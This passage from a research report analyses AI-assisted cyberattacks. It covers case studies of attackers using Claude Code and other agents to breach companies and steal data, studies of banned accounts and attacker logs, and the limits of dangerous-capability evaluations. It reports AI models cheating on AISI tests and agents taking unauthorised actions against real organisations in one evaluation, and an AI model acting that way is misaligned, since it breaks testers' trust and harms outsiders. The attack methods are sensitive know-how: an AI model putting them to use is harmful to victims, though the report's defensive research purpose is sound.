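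Several victims' replies to Reuters make the total of 100 sound less alarming. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the attack had hit a separate site that held only product support information, and the engine manufacturer Cummins was investigating a site run by an outside supplier. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the attacker took. Companies have reasons to play down a breach, but breaking into a product support site is much less serious than copying a production database, which the June attacker did. Fagerland thinks the attacker wanted to gain lasting access to shops and payment systems and profit from it later.

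This attacker may be the same as the one in Gambit's September report. Both wrote in Chinese, attacked online shops and used Cairn with DeepSeek and Claude models. According to InternetUA, the earlier attacker kept creating new servers after Gambit and its partners began shutting down the old ones. If they are one person or group, there is less evidence that such attackers are common.

Similar attacks continued in November. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) summarises a report by the security company SOCRadar on an operator who ran Strix against 26 payment and affiliate companies and took card data from three payment processors. SOCRadar is moderately confident that Cairn's agents extracted the data. Its findings come from a server the operator had left open.

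### What the cases have in common

The attackers gave short instructions regardless of their skill. The retail attacker, who could spot a misplaced script, wrote instructions much like those of the June attacker, who apparently could not write an exploit. The short instructions in the June case are therefore almost useless as evidence that the attacker was a novice.

Most of the victims had weaknesses that were easy to prevent. The Mexican agencies ran outdated software, the FortiGate owners used weak passwords, and Aur0ra started with stolen credentials. The attacks on online shops are a partial exception, because the agents found unpublished flaws in individual companies' websites, though these were often old types of flaw. One attack that Gambit reconstructed began with SQL injection, which attackers also used against TalkTalk in 2015.

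Almost all of this evidence exists because an attacker was careless. Check Point Research found that every operation in its review came to light through an attacker's mistake or an AI provider's monitoring, rather than the victims' defences. An experienced ransomware group also left its server open, so the researchers' sample may be less biased towards unskilled attackers than it first appears. But Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open panels and assumes that such groups know how to secure them.

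### More ability or more victims

The attackers gave their AI very different amounts of independence. The FortiGate attacker got plans and programs from the AI but had to handle most surprises alone. The June attacker set a goal, waited for Claude to finish and then pushed it to continue. The attacker with 1,200 targets could leave agents running for a day. In Forlini (2026), *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji explains that models can attack with less supervision because they have become much better at writing code and using other software.

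More independent agents should help novices by leaving them fewer decisions. But an attacker who wants to run hundreds of agents has to install several programs, pay for and connect the models, and keep supplying targets. Someone who can do that is probably not a beginner. The June attacker needed less preparation because Claude Code was already working on the machine they stole it from.

The June breach and the FortiGate campaign are the best evidence that AI gives people abilities they lack. In both cases, investigators saw signs that the attacker could not do important parts of the work, and the AI did some of those parts. The FortiGate case also shows the limits of that help, because Amazon recorded what the attacker failed to do. OALABS's published findings on the June breach are mostly about what worked.

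The Aur0ra, retail and 1,200-target cases are much better evidence of scale than of AI uplift to novices. Two of the operators seem to have had relevant skills, and nobody has established how skilled the third was. The cases could still matter for novices, because a beginner can download the same open-source programs, but none of the cases shows a beginner managing to use them.

The Mexican breach is harder to compare. Claude and GPT-4.1 clearly increased the number of servers the attacker could handle, but the accounts don't show what the attacker could have done alone. An assessment like Amazon's, based on the 1,088 recorded instructions, might settle this.

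The last column of the table is a judgement about what the published evidence supports best. AI may have added both ability and scale in every case.

| Case | Operator's apparent skill | AI used | Scale | What the attacker got | What AI mainly added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 companies, reported June 2026 | Low, but not a complete beginner | Claude Code, some Codex | At least 14 companies | Databases and credentials, no confirmed income | Ability |
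| Mexican agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | Ungraded, probably some programming | Claude Code, GPT-4.1 | Nine agencies | Access to hundreds of millions of records, a service for fake tax certificates | Scale, perhaps ability |
| FortiGate firewalls, January to February 2026 | Low to medium | At least two commercial services | More than 600 devices | Staff credentials and access to internal networks | Some ability, and scale |
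| Aur0ra, reported August 2026 | Familiar with ransomware methods | Cursor | Seven companies | Access to company networks for extortion | Speed and scale |
| Online retailers, from July 2026 | Some web development | DeepSeek, GLM and Claude models | At least 27 companies in six days | At least 600,000 card records | Scale |
| 1,200 websites, from September 2026 | Unknown | DeepSeek, Claude Code | More than 100 sites | Access to websites, data theft not established | Scale |

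## What do studies of many attackers show about skill?

Between June and September 2026, security researchers published three broad reviews of how attackers use AI, which seem to disagree about how much skill matters. Anthropic, which produced two of them, argues that an attacker's own ability matters much less than it used to. Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that ability largely determines how much an attacker gets out of AI. Many people could repeat the June attack if Anthropic is right, but if Talos is right, most people with so little skill would do worse, and the June attacker may have been lucky or more capable than they looked.

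### The 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each user had done with Claude and matched the summaries to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave them 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. The sample leaves out banned accounts with too little detail to classify, as well as attackers Anthropic didn't catch.

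Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up three parts: the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their parts, so a zero in any part makes the total zero. The researchers chose addition so that an attacker who had written working malware would still stand out even if nobody knew of a victim. As a result, someone who never broke into anything can get a high score. The score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

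The score includes a rating of the attacker's technical sophistication. When the researchers removed this rating, its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring 0.28 gives about 0.08, so differences in skill account for only about 8 per cent of the differences in the rest of the score.

The number of techniques an attacker used was an equally poor guide to risk, with a correlation of 0.27. The state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had a risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The written analysis gives a median of 16 techniques for all accounts but doesn't break it down by skill, so the earlier comparison of about 16 techniques for the least skilled and 20 for the most skilled deserves some caution. Guru and colleagues remark that five years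 ago even 16 techniques might have suggested a mature, well-funded operation.

Errors in the skill ratings could partly explain the weak link between skill and risk. Anthropic bases the ratings on what people do on its services and on other threat intelligence. When Claude writes an impressive program for someone, it is hard to tell how much of the skill is the user's. Random errors of this kind would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

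The highest-risk attackers stood out more for the kind of work they gave Claude. About 69 per cent of accounts used it to develop tools, mostly malware, but only 54 accounts used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The scoring seems to give extra weight to this kind of work, which may explain part of the gap. The June attacker, who had Claude search inside one company's systems after another, resembles the high-risk minority in this respect despite having little skill.

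The finding that attracted most attention was that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, but attackers asked for less help developing malware and more help with tasks such as listing the accounts on a system they had already entered. Guru and colleagues write that more low- and mid-skilled users were doing this, and that the shift didn't require anyone to become more skilled.

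They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The percentage covers the attackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it would also rise if investigators spent more time on serious cases. It is reasonable evidence that more attackers are using Claude during live break-ins, but it doesn't show how many of those break-ins succeeded.

Four-fifths of the attackers used Claude Code, but those who used only the chat interface had about the same risk scores. The similar scores are weak evidence on whether coding agents help beginners more than chatbots do, because a person who asks a chatbot for malware and can't get it to run may score as high as someone whose agent gets it working.

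### What Talos found in attackers' logs

Talos studied prompt logs that attackers had left exposed. It doesn't say how many people or logs it reviewed, and it chose its examples to show a range of activity. Its conclusion about skill is therefore based on a close reading of individual cases rather than statistics. But the logs show how attackers responded when a program failed, which a risk score can't show.

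The clearest novice is the person mentioned earlier who barely understood the tool they were building to knock websites offline. They told the model they wanted to test their home network's defences, and it produced a tool with the basic functions. They then complained that machines weren't connecting properly and that the program was too large for the server. The person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, which the tool was supposed to direct.

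By this point the model was treating the requests as suspicious and kept objecting. An experienced programmer could have repaired the unfinished code alone, but this operator had to persuade the model again each time something broke. Talos concludes that people like this can make malicious tools that technically work but have trouble improving them. It is less clear how the operator got control of the televisions. If the operator hijacked them without AI, they had some ability that the conversation doesn't show.

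Another attacker had some training in security testing but repeatedly asked how to run the code that the AI wrote. At this person's request, the agent tried around 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none worked. The agent competently wrote the program, fixed its memory problems and monitored it, but an agent can carry out a poor plan for a long time if nobody recognises that it is poor.

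Hephaestus, at the other extreme, is a toolkit that could carry out an attack without any human action, from researching the victim to gaining lasting access. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents and wrote 15 playbooks for different stages. They used it for several months and broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no sign of objections in the models' responses.

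The evidence about the operators' skill is mostly the toolkit itself. Talos expects such toolkits to spread because AI can write them and agents can then improve them by studying the logs of earlier attacks. If so, a good toolkit doesn't prove that a skilled person made it. Analysts who judge skill by results will always find that skilled attackers get better results. The argument is stronger for the operator with the televisions, whose questions showed a lack of understanding independently of the tool's quality.

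Poor tools can also do damage. The French-speaking attacker's system for collecting credentials had features that didn't work, but Talos found data from 54 of the 9,180 machines on the target list in the recovered files. That is a success rate of about 0.6 per cent if the attacker tried them all.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers a small number of notable attackers in more detail. It assesses their operations for uplift in speed, scale, and depth, which seems to mean how far the attacker gets into each victim's systems and what they can do there. The report describes these effects in its cyber cases without quantifying them, so readers can't use it to rank the attackers by uplift.

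The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters show all three. One went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. This second affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. On depth, Anthropic writes that the operators often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left Claude to find the valuable data.

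Depth is the part of the measure closest to a lower skill barrier, because it covers things the attacker might have been unable to do without AI. But these attackers are a doubtful example of low skill. Anthropic cites them to support its claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", but later in the same report includes them among "several advanced threat actors". An experienced thief isn't a novice just because a particular company's systems are new to them, since no expert knows every system.

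The lone French-speaking activist who attacked political parties and media organisations is a better candidate. Anthropic uses this case to argue that AI can turn low-level activists into the equivalent of advanced hacking groups. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Claude helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used website program, and the exploit worked on at least four victims. The June attacker used only known flaws, as far as the published accounts show.

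The activist also built a website where anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement. It combined the stolen files with tens of millions of rows from older data leaks. Anthropic says that one person built the whole site, which would once have been a big project for a small team. But the case description includes little about what this person could do before using AI. They had a custom scanner for finding other people's API keys and managed several agents at once, which suggests real ability, unless Claude did most of that work too.

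In a third case, the attackers were partly trained. At least two members of a Chinese espionage operation were undergraduates studying computer engineering, and one had been an intern at a security company. The group had Claude search for flaws in network equipment around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Some of the findings may not have been real or usable, but the group's own lab tests confirmed several flaws in a major security product. The case is good evidence that AI can help students do work that used to need senior researchers, but students in a relevant subject are already much more skilled than the attacker in the June case.

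### Is the skill gap closing?

Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and Talos comes from their different comparisons. Anthropic mostly compares attackers today with attackers a year or more ago, while Talos compares novices with experts who have the same kinds of AI. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of building a working attack tool from 5 to 40 per cent, and an expert's from 50 to 95 per cent. The novice is now eight times as likely to succeed as before, which fits Anthropic's account. But the expert's lead has grown from 45 percentage points to 55, which fits Talos's.

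The studies also measure different outcomes. Guru and colleagues recorded which techniques people used AI for and how worrying the activity was. On that measure, the operator with the televisions and the makers of Hephaestus both count as developing malicious tools, although the operator's tool barely worked and Hephaestus ran whole attacks unattended. AI could give everyone almost the same range of techniques and still leave large differences in quality.

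Some of the disagreement remains, because Anthropic also writes that state-sponsored groups and small criminal ones now differ mainly in their intentions and no longer in sophistication. This is very hard to reconcile with logs that show one person unable to get a basic tool to work and another who has automated an entire operation.

Anthropic's own earlier study also gives a reason to doubt it. Guru and colleagues found that the most dangerous attackers stood out by the software they built around the model to link the stages of an attack. Building that software has usually taken skill, though a different skill from writing exploits. Guru and colleagues expect that low-skilled attackers will eventually be able to run such systems too, and free attack frameworks may already be speeding this up.

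The most plausible reading is that knowing how to write an exploit matters less than it did, but judgement about targets, plans and results still matters a lot. The June attacker fits this fairly well. Claude made up for the attacker's lack of exploit skills, and the attacker got into at least 14 companies but failed to open the Bitcoin wallet and apparently found no buyer for the data.

Researchers could test the question more directly with logs they already have. One group could grade each attacker's skill from their questions and corrections alone, and another could grade what the attack achieved without seeing those messages. The correlation between the grades would show how much skill still matters. Using separate groups would keep analysts from inferring an attacker's skill from the results, or the results from the skill.

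### What three experts gained

A case from July 2026 shows what highly skilled people can do with the same company's models. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how three researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, got into OpenAI's internal code repositories in less than 72 hours with Claude's help.

The researchers came up with the plan. They suspected that the login system of OpenAI's public forum might lead to the company's other services. They knew from earlier study that the forum's software, Discourse, was hard to attack directly, so they turned to a component it uses to process images. They had Claude Opus 4.8 examine that component, and it found that the installed version lacked some security fixes.

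The first exploit worked on the researchers' own copy of the forum but failed on OpenAI's, where a protection randomises the memory locations a program uses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and the new model quickly found a way past the protection, according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026). Deutscher dates these events to June, but the researchers' timeline runs from 23 to 25 July.

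Once inside the forum, they used a flaw in OpenAI's login system to take over an employee's ChatGPT account, which was connected to the company's code. They submitted a harmless proposed change to prove their access, then stopped. OpenAI paid them $6,500. The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, in *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), calls the whole episode an authorised test, but OpenAI told the researchers that its bounty rules explicitly excluded the forum and that it paid only for the flaw in its own systems.

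Most cases don't allow a comparison between models, but these attackers changed models partway through, and Opus 5 soon succeeded against the same target where Opus 4.8 had failed. This shows what Opus 5 added to Opus 4.8, but not what AI added to the three experts' own skill. They might also have got past the protection with the older model in another week. 第一财经 reports that they used a version of Opus 4.8 for qualified security researchers, so a novice with an ordinary account would have started with less.

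Their skill mattered most in deciding where to look. Talos describes a would-be bug hunter who asked for critical flaws of every kind at once, then became frustrated and told the model to be more creative, which gave it no useful direction. The Hacktron team instead told the model which component to inspect and why a flaw there might be useful.

An earlier experiment gives a rough idea of how much guidance an expert may have to provide. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, used Claude Opus to build a working attack on an outdated version of the engine behind Chrome. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* reports that this took about a week, $2,283 in AI costs and roughly 20 hours of hands-on guidance. A novice might be able to afford the AI costs but couldn't provide the guidance. The best models of late 2026 probably need less guidance.

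### Have attacks increased?

If agents had already turned large numbers of novices into successful attackers, there should be more attacks overall. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, explains why cheaper attacks could also change who the victims are. An attack is worth trying, on average, when:

p × V > C

Here p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker would earn from it, and C is the cost of trying. A 5 per cent chance of earning $2,000 is worth $100, which justifies spending $20 on AI use but not $500 worth of the attacker's time. Small companies that attackers used to ignore could become worthwhile targets.

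The same calculation applies to experts, who start with a higher p. A rise in attacks on small companies would therefore show that attacks had become cheaper, but not that the attackers had become less skilled.

The number of software flaws that attackers exploit is one possible measure, but it is hard to interpret. In a hypothetical case where the flaws recorded in a year double from 50,000 to 100,000 and attackers exploit 1 per cent of them in both years, the number exploited doubles from 500 to 1,000.

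The number of exploited flaws in this example doubles from 500 to 1,000, even though the share stays steady. This could mean that there are more attackers, or that the same attackers have more flaws to choose from. Better detection of attacks could also explain part of the increase.

The count is a poor test of novice uplift because it includes each exploited flaw only once, no matter how many people use it. CitrixBleed 2 was already on the US government's list of exploited flaws in July 2025, so the June 2026 attacker's use of it didn't raise the total. A thousand more beginners could use coding agents to attack flaws already on the list without changing the count.

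Counts of breaches and losses would be more useful, but the main annual reports for 2026, including the FBI's tally of reported internet crime, are due in 2027. Even a large increase in losses would be hard to interpret, because losses were growing quickly before coding agents were common. The FBI recorded more than $16 billion in losses for 2024, mostly from fraud. That was about a third more than in 2023, and Claude Code didn't come out until 2025. Novices who break in but fail to make money, as the June attacker apparently did, would also add very little to the losses, so a count of breached companies by size and method of entry would be a better way to detect them.

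## Would dangerous-capability evaluations have predicted this case?

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack practice systems, and they publish many of the results in a document called a system card. Outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), run similar tests. Researchers call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations.

By the end of February 2026, early in the June attacker's campaign, published results gave good reason to expect that Claude could exploit known flaws on poorly protected systems. They gave much less reason to expect that someone with so little skill could use it to breach 14 companies, because hardly any tests had included unskilled users.

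### Hacking puzzles

Most cyber evaluations include capture-the-flag puzzles. A common set is Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model succeeded in 93 per cent of its attempts at the 37 puzzles Anthropic ran. Opus 4.5, the version OALABS names in the June case, succeeded in 79 per cent. Opus 4.6 solved every puzzle when given 30 tries at each. Anthropic therefore considers Cybench saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to show further progress.

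AISI grades its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of them. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight require more than ten years in the field. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, did about as well on the 70 puzzles as Opus 4.5.

A puzzle is known in advance to contain a flaw and to have been solved before, so it doesn't test whether a model can decide which machines are worth attacking and when to give up on one, as a real attacker must. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers the Codex model in the June case, acknowledges that puzzles test only scripted routes and isolated skills.

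Developers also stop reporting the easier puzzles as models improve. OpenAI used to publish results at high-school, college and professional level, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it reported only the professional level. Professional-level puzzles require at least two linked steps, and a model can't solve them by copying a textbook example. Reporting only the hardest puzzles makes sense for finding the limits of a model's ability. But most of the flaws in the June case had public exploit code, so the easier puzzles may have been more relevant.

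### Writing exploits

Other tests, such as CyberGym, use real software. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which a model has to reproduce a known flaw. According to *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Opus 4.6 succeeded at 67 per cent of them on the first try, and the newer Mythos Preview at 83 per cent. These tasks are closer to what Claude did for the June attacker, but reproducing a flaw may only require making the program crash, while an attacker has to get data from the program or take control of it.

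OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 34 of the 40 flaws in CVE-Bench, all of which come from real web applications. It told the model what to achieve but withheld the application's source code and the description of the flaw. CVE-Bench also has an easier setting that includes the description, which better matches the June attacks because Claude looked up the public descriptions itself. OpenAI's version probably understates how well the model could exploit a publicly described flaw.

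According to Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*, 55 per cent of the models in an earlier round of tests by the security company Forescout failed at basic vulnerability research, and 93 per cent failed to develop an exploit. In the 2026 tests, every model completed both research tasks and half wrote a simple exploit without help. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 also completed a more complex exploit. Kimi's results give some support to the OALABS editor's suggestion that it could have done the attacker's work, although two exploits are a very small sample.

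Newer test sets resemble the June case even less. Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on five sets of tasks, including one based on the Firefox browser. Exploiting a current browser is much harder than exploiting a flaw that a company has left unfixed for six months.

### Attacks on a practice network

A cyber range tests whether a model can link the steps of an attack. AISI built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos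 Preview finished it in six of ten.

Opus 4.5 got about as far as GLM-5.2, which stalled around step 11, a third of the way through the attack. Getting that far could still be enough to steal a company's data, because the last step is a complete takeover of the network and the June attacker only needed a database worth copying. On a badly run network, an intruder might reach one within a few steps.

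The range also doesn't test the break-in, because the model starts with access to the network. The range has no defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm, so AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended company. This uncertainty matters less for predicting the June breach if most of the victims had neglected their security.

OpenAI's range has 11 shorter scenarios, and several of them begin with a break-in through a vulnerable website. GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. To pass a scenario, it had to succeed at least once in 16 tries. If a model has a chance p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is:

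P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an evaluation allows 16 tries and counts one success as a pass, a model with a 10 per cent chance per try would pass about 81 per cent of the time. A criminal who doesn't care which company they break into also gets many tries. The comparison is imperfect because some companies won't have any flaw that the model can exploit.

### Trials with novices

Few studies have measured what novices can do with these models. In the main randomised trial, by Aguirre and colleagues at RAND, participants attempted three chains of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, some without AI and some with chatbots based on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains, and most of the differences between the groups were too small to rule out chance.

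On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which suggests that AI mainly helped them get started. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40 per cent of that group had to follow up at least three times.

RAND published this trial on 28 May 2026, less than three weeks before the OALABS analysis. Anyone who relied on it would have expected a novice with AI to achieve very little. On 25 June, Sperisen and colleagues published their retest of the same challenges with Claude Code. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people running it mostly just dealt with frozen processes.

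The retest used an agent instead of a chatbot and also used newer models, including Opus 4.6, so it can't show how much each change mattered or whether Opus 4.5 would have done as well. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had left behind on the practice system, which makes its result look better. Real attackers can get the same advantage from a server that an earlier intruder has already broken into.

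The other evidence on novices is weaker. Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on puzzles. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, in a three-day contest with 36 challenges. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker results for less skilled teams. MSP Channel's *AI vs. human* adds that AI could help these teams complete more challenges but that they were 12.5 per cent slower on average. The contest was not a randomised trial, so the teams with AI may have differed in other ways. Being slower also matters much less to a criminal with several months than to a team with three days.

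### What the system cards predicted

Anthropic had considered this kind of attacker. Its system card for Opus 4.6 describes the threat of low-level groups using AI against poorly protected targets, and suggests that web puzzles are particularly relevant to novices who struggle to interpret scan results. Opus 4.6 solved all 13 web puzzles it attempted.

The table compares the closest test results with what happened in the June case.

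| Stage | Closest test result | June case |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | The tests gave the model its targets | The attacker supplied searches and address ranges |
| Getting in | Opus 4.5 succeeded in 79% of attempts at Cybench puzzles | Claude exploited known flaws with little guidance |
| Exploring the network | Opus 4.5 got about a third of the way through AISI's range | Claude found passwords and routes further in |
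| Taking data | GPT-5.2-Codex passed some range scenarios that included collecting data | Claude copied whole databases |
| Making money | None | The logs show no confirmed profit |
| Staying hidden | GPT-5.2-Codex passed 49% of evasion tests | The attacker left their name and home IP address in the logs |

The tests were most useful for predicting the technical stages. Anyone who knew these scores and how many companies leave old flaws unfixed should not have been surprised that Claude could break into some of them. But the cyber section of Anthropic's card describes no test that paired the model with a novice. A US government institute tested Opus 4.6 for a week, both alone and as an assistant on real tasks, but the people the model assisted were experts.

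OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below its "High" level of cyber capability, which covers models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. One reason was that the model was inconsistent, and OpenAI argued that even occasional mistakes rule out attacks on the scale it was worried about. That may be true against a company that responds to the first alarm, but on a neglected server an attacker whose exploit fails may lose only a few minutes. The June breach doesn't show that OpenAI's rating was wrong, because the attacker barely used Codex for break-ins and the victims may not have been well protected.

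The evasion result comes from the security company Irregular, whose tests measure whether a model can get past monitoring and defences. Even a model with a perfect score would not have protected the June attacker from being exposed by their own session logs, unless it had warned them about the logs.

### What a weak operator can add

Most of these tests run the model alone, so they can miss the help that even an unskilled person provides. Irregular also tested GPT-5.2-Codex on CyScenarioBench, which requires planning over many stages and recovering from surprises. The model solved none of the challenges. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that the next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did well on short tasks but lost track over longer ones and didn't adapt when an early assumption proved wrong.

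The June attacker could make up for some of this without knowing how to write an exploit, by starting a new session when an old one got stuck, telling Claude to continue after its first success, or moving on to another company. AISI points out that a model may stall on its range because it lacks hacking ability or because it can't sustain a long plan. If the problem is planning, a person who only tells the model to continue might help a lot.

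A novice can also make the agent perform worse by giving it a poor plan, as one of the attackers in the Talos logs did. A novice using a model can therefore do better or worse than the model scores when working alone.

Tests may also understate the danger because they limit how long a model can work, while an attacker with stolen accounts has little reason to do so. In its study of task length, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, so that it can compare models over time. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus Research raised its limit from two million tokens to ten million, the length of the tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete half the time rose from about three hours of expert work to more than ten.

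### A better test

A better test of novice uplift would recruit people who resemble the June attacker. They might know how to rent a server but not how to write an exploit. A separate group of complete beginners would show whether the result depends on that basic knowledge.

Participants would be randomly assigned to one of three groups. The control group would get a search engine, ordinary scanners and public exploit code. The second group would get the same tools plus a chatbot, and the third would get the same tools plus a coding agent. The difference between the second and third groups' results would show how much the agent adds to the model's advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* offers a good example of how to set up the control group. It blocked AI services on both the participants' devices and the network, and it described each task only by its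 goal so that the instructions didn't teach people how to do it.

The targets would be practice copies of small companies' networks, with the old files and unused accounts that real ones have. Some would have flaws that had been public for months, while others would be up to date and have a defender watching for intruders. Participants would choose from more companies than they had time to attack. Researchers would count the companies each participant breached and record how far each attack got, whether a defender noticed, and whether the participant could tell when the agent wrongly reported success.

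The safeguards should stay on for at least part of the trial, because the June attacker had to get past Claude's refusals. The biology researchers used models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Removing them is useful for measuring what a model can do, but running the trial both with and without safeguards would show how much difference they make to a novice.

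Participants in a trial have permission to attack the systems, so a model that accepts their claim of authorisation is not making a mistake. The trial should therefore include requests that look criminal even in an authorised test, such as ranking the victims by how much ransom they might pay.

Making money is the hardest stage to test, because researchers can't extort real companies. Specialists who have handled ransom cases could judge the participants' plans, but a plan they rate highly may still fail to get a victim to pay.

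### Cost and safety

A trial needs enough people to distinguish a real effect from luck. For two groups of equal size, a common estimate of the number needed in each is:

n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the share of people who succeed without AI and p₁ is the share who succeed with it. The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none. If 20 per cent of novices succeed without AI, and AI adds 18 percentage points, as on RAND's easiest chain, a trial would need about 96 novices per group. RAND's trial had 157 participants in total, including the technical ones, so it could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

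Paying three groups of 96 people for eight hours each, at an invented rate of $30 an hour, would cost about $69,000. A long run on AISI's range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5, so one such run for each person with an agent would add about $8,000. Building the networks and employing defenders would probably cost more. Sperisen and colleagues want tests with active defenders but warn that such tests are far more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

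Whenever a new model comes out, researchers could update the results for less money by repeating only the part of the trial with the agent and reusing the control group's results. This would work as long as the ordinary tools and the kind of people in the trial stayed about the same.

Realistic tests can also harm outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. A novice might not notice when an agent leaves the practice network, so the organisers would need controls that don't depend on the participant.

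Disconnecting the network from the internet is the simplest protection, but then the agent couldn't look up publicly known flaws the way Claude did in June. The organisers could give it stored copies of the relevant pages instead. They would also be teaching the participants to break into computers. Screening the participants and using only flaws that already have fixes would reduce the risk but not remove it.

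### Checking the tests against real attacks

Researchers could use recovered session logs to check whether a test predicts what happens outside the laboratory. With a full list of the companies the June attacker tried to breach, they could build practice systems with the same flaws and give the same model the attacker's instructions. If Claude broke into 60 per cent of the practice systems but had broken into only 5 per cent of the real ones, the practice systems would be too easy. If it did better against the real companies, the test would be missing something, perhaps the attacker's help.

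Researchers already use logs to check test scores. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes a run of Cybench with surprisingly low scores. When the researchers read the logs, they found that the agent had sometimes refused to take important steps, often because it considered them too dangerous. From the scores alone, this would have looked like a lack of ability. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed some of the refusals because models phrase them in different ways. A search of the June logs could miss refusals for the same reason, so researchers would have to read a sample of sessions as well as count policy notices.

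Testers can also use logs to find scores that are too high. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in one set of AISI tests used shortcuts or broke the rules. A criminal can use any route that works, so a shortcut should count if it would also work against a real company, but not if it depends on a mistake in the test's setup.

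The June logs cover only one attacker and contain victims' passwords and personal data. An institute such as AISI could analyse them confidentially and publish only the totals for each stage. Cisco Talos could add its larger collection of prompt logs. Anthropic and OpenAI could do the most useful version of this check, because any records they keep of banned accounts would also cover attackers who never exposed their own logs, including more of the novices who failed.

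## What does the case change in threat models and safety thresholds?

AI developers decide which abilities call for stronger safeguards with the help of threat models, which describe who might misuse a model, how they would do it and how much damage they could cause. The developers' industry body issued guidance on cyberattacks in February 2026, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws and techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. A scenario like that covers one attack. Estimating the harm from many attackers takes a multiplication:

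L = N × A × P × D

L is the total loss in a year, N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts per attacker, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average loss per successful attempt. Murray and colleagues build their nine risk models from the same four factors.

Novice uplift mainly raises N and P, while expert uplift mostly raises A and D, because an expert's chance of success may already be high. In the invented figures below, AI doubles the number of novices and quadruples their success rate, while its only effect on experts is to triple the number of targets they attack.

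| Group | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Loss per success | Successes | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% | $50,000 | 50 | $2.5 million |
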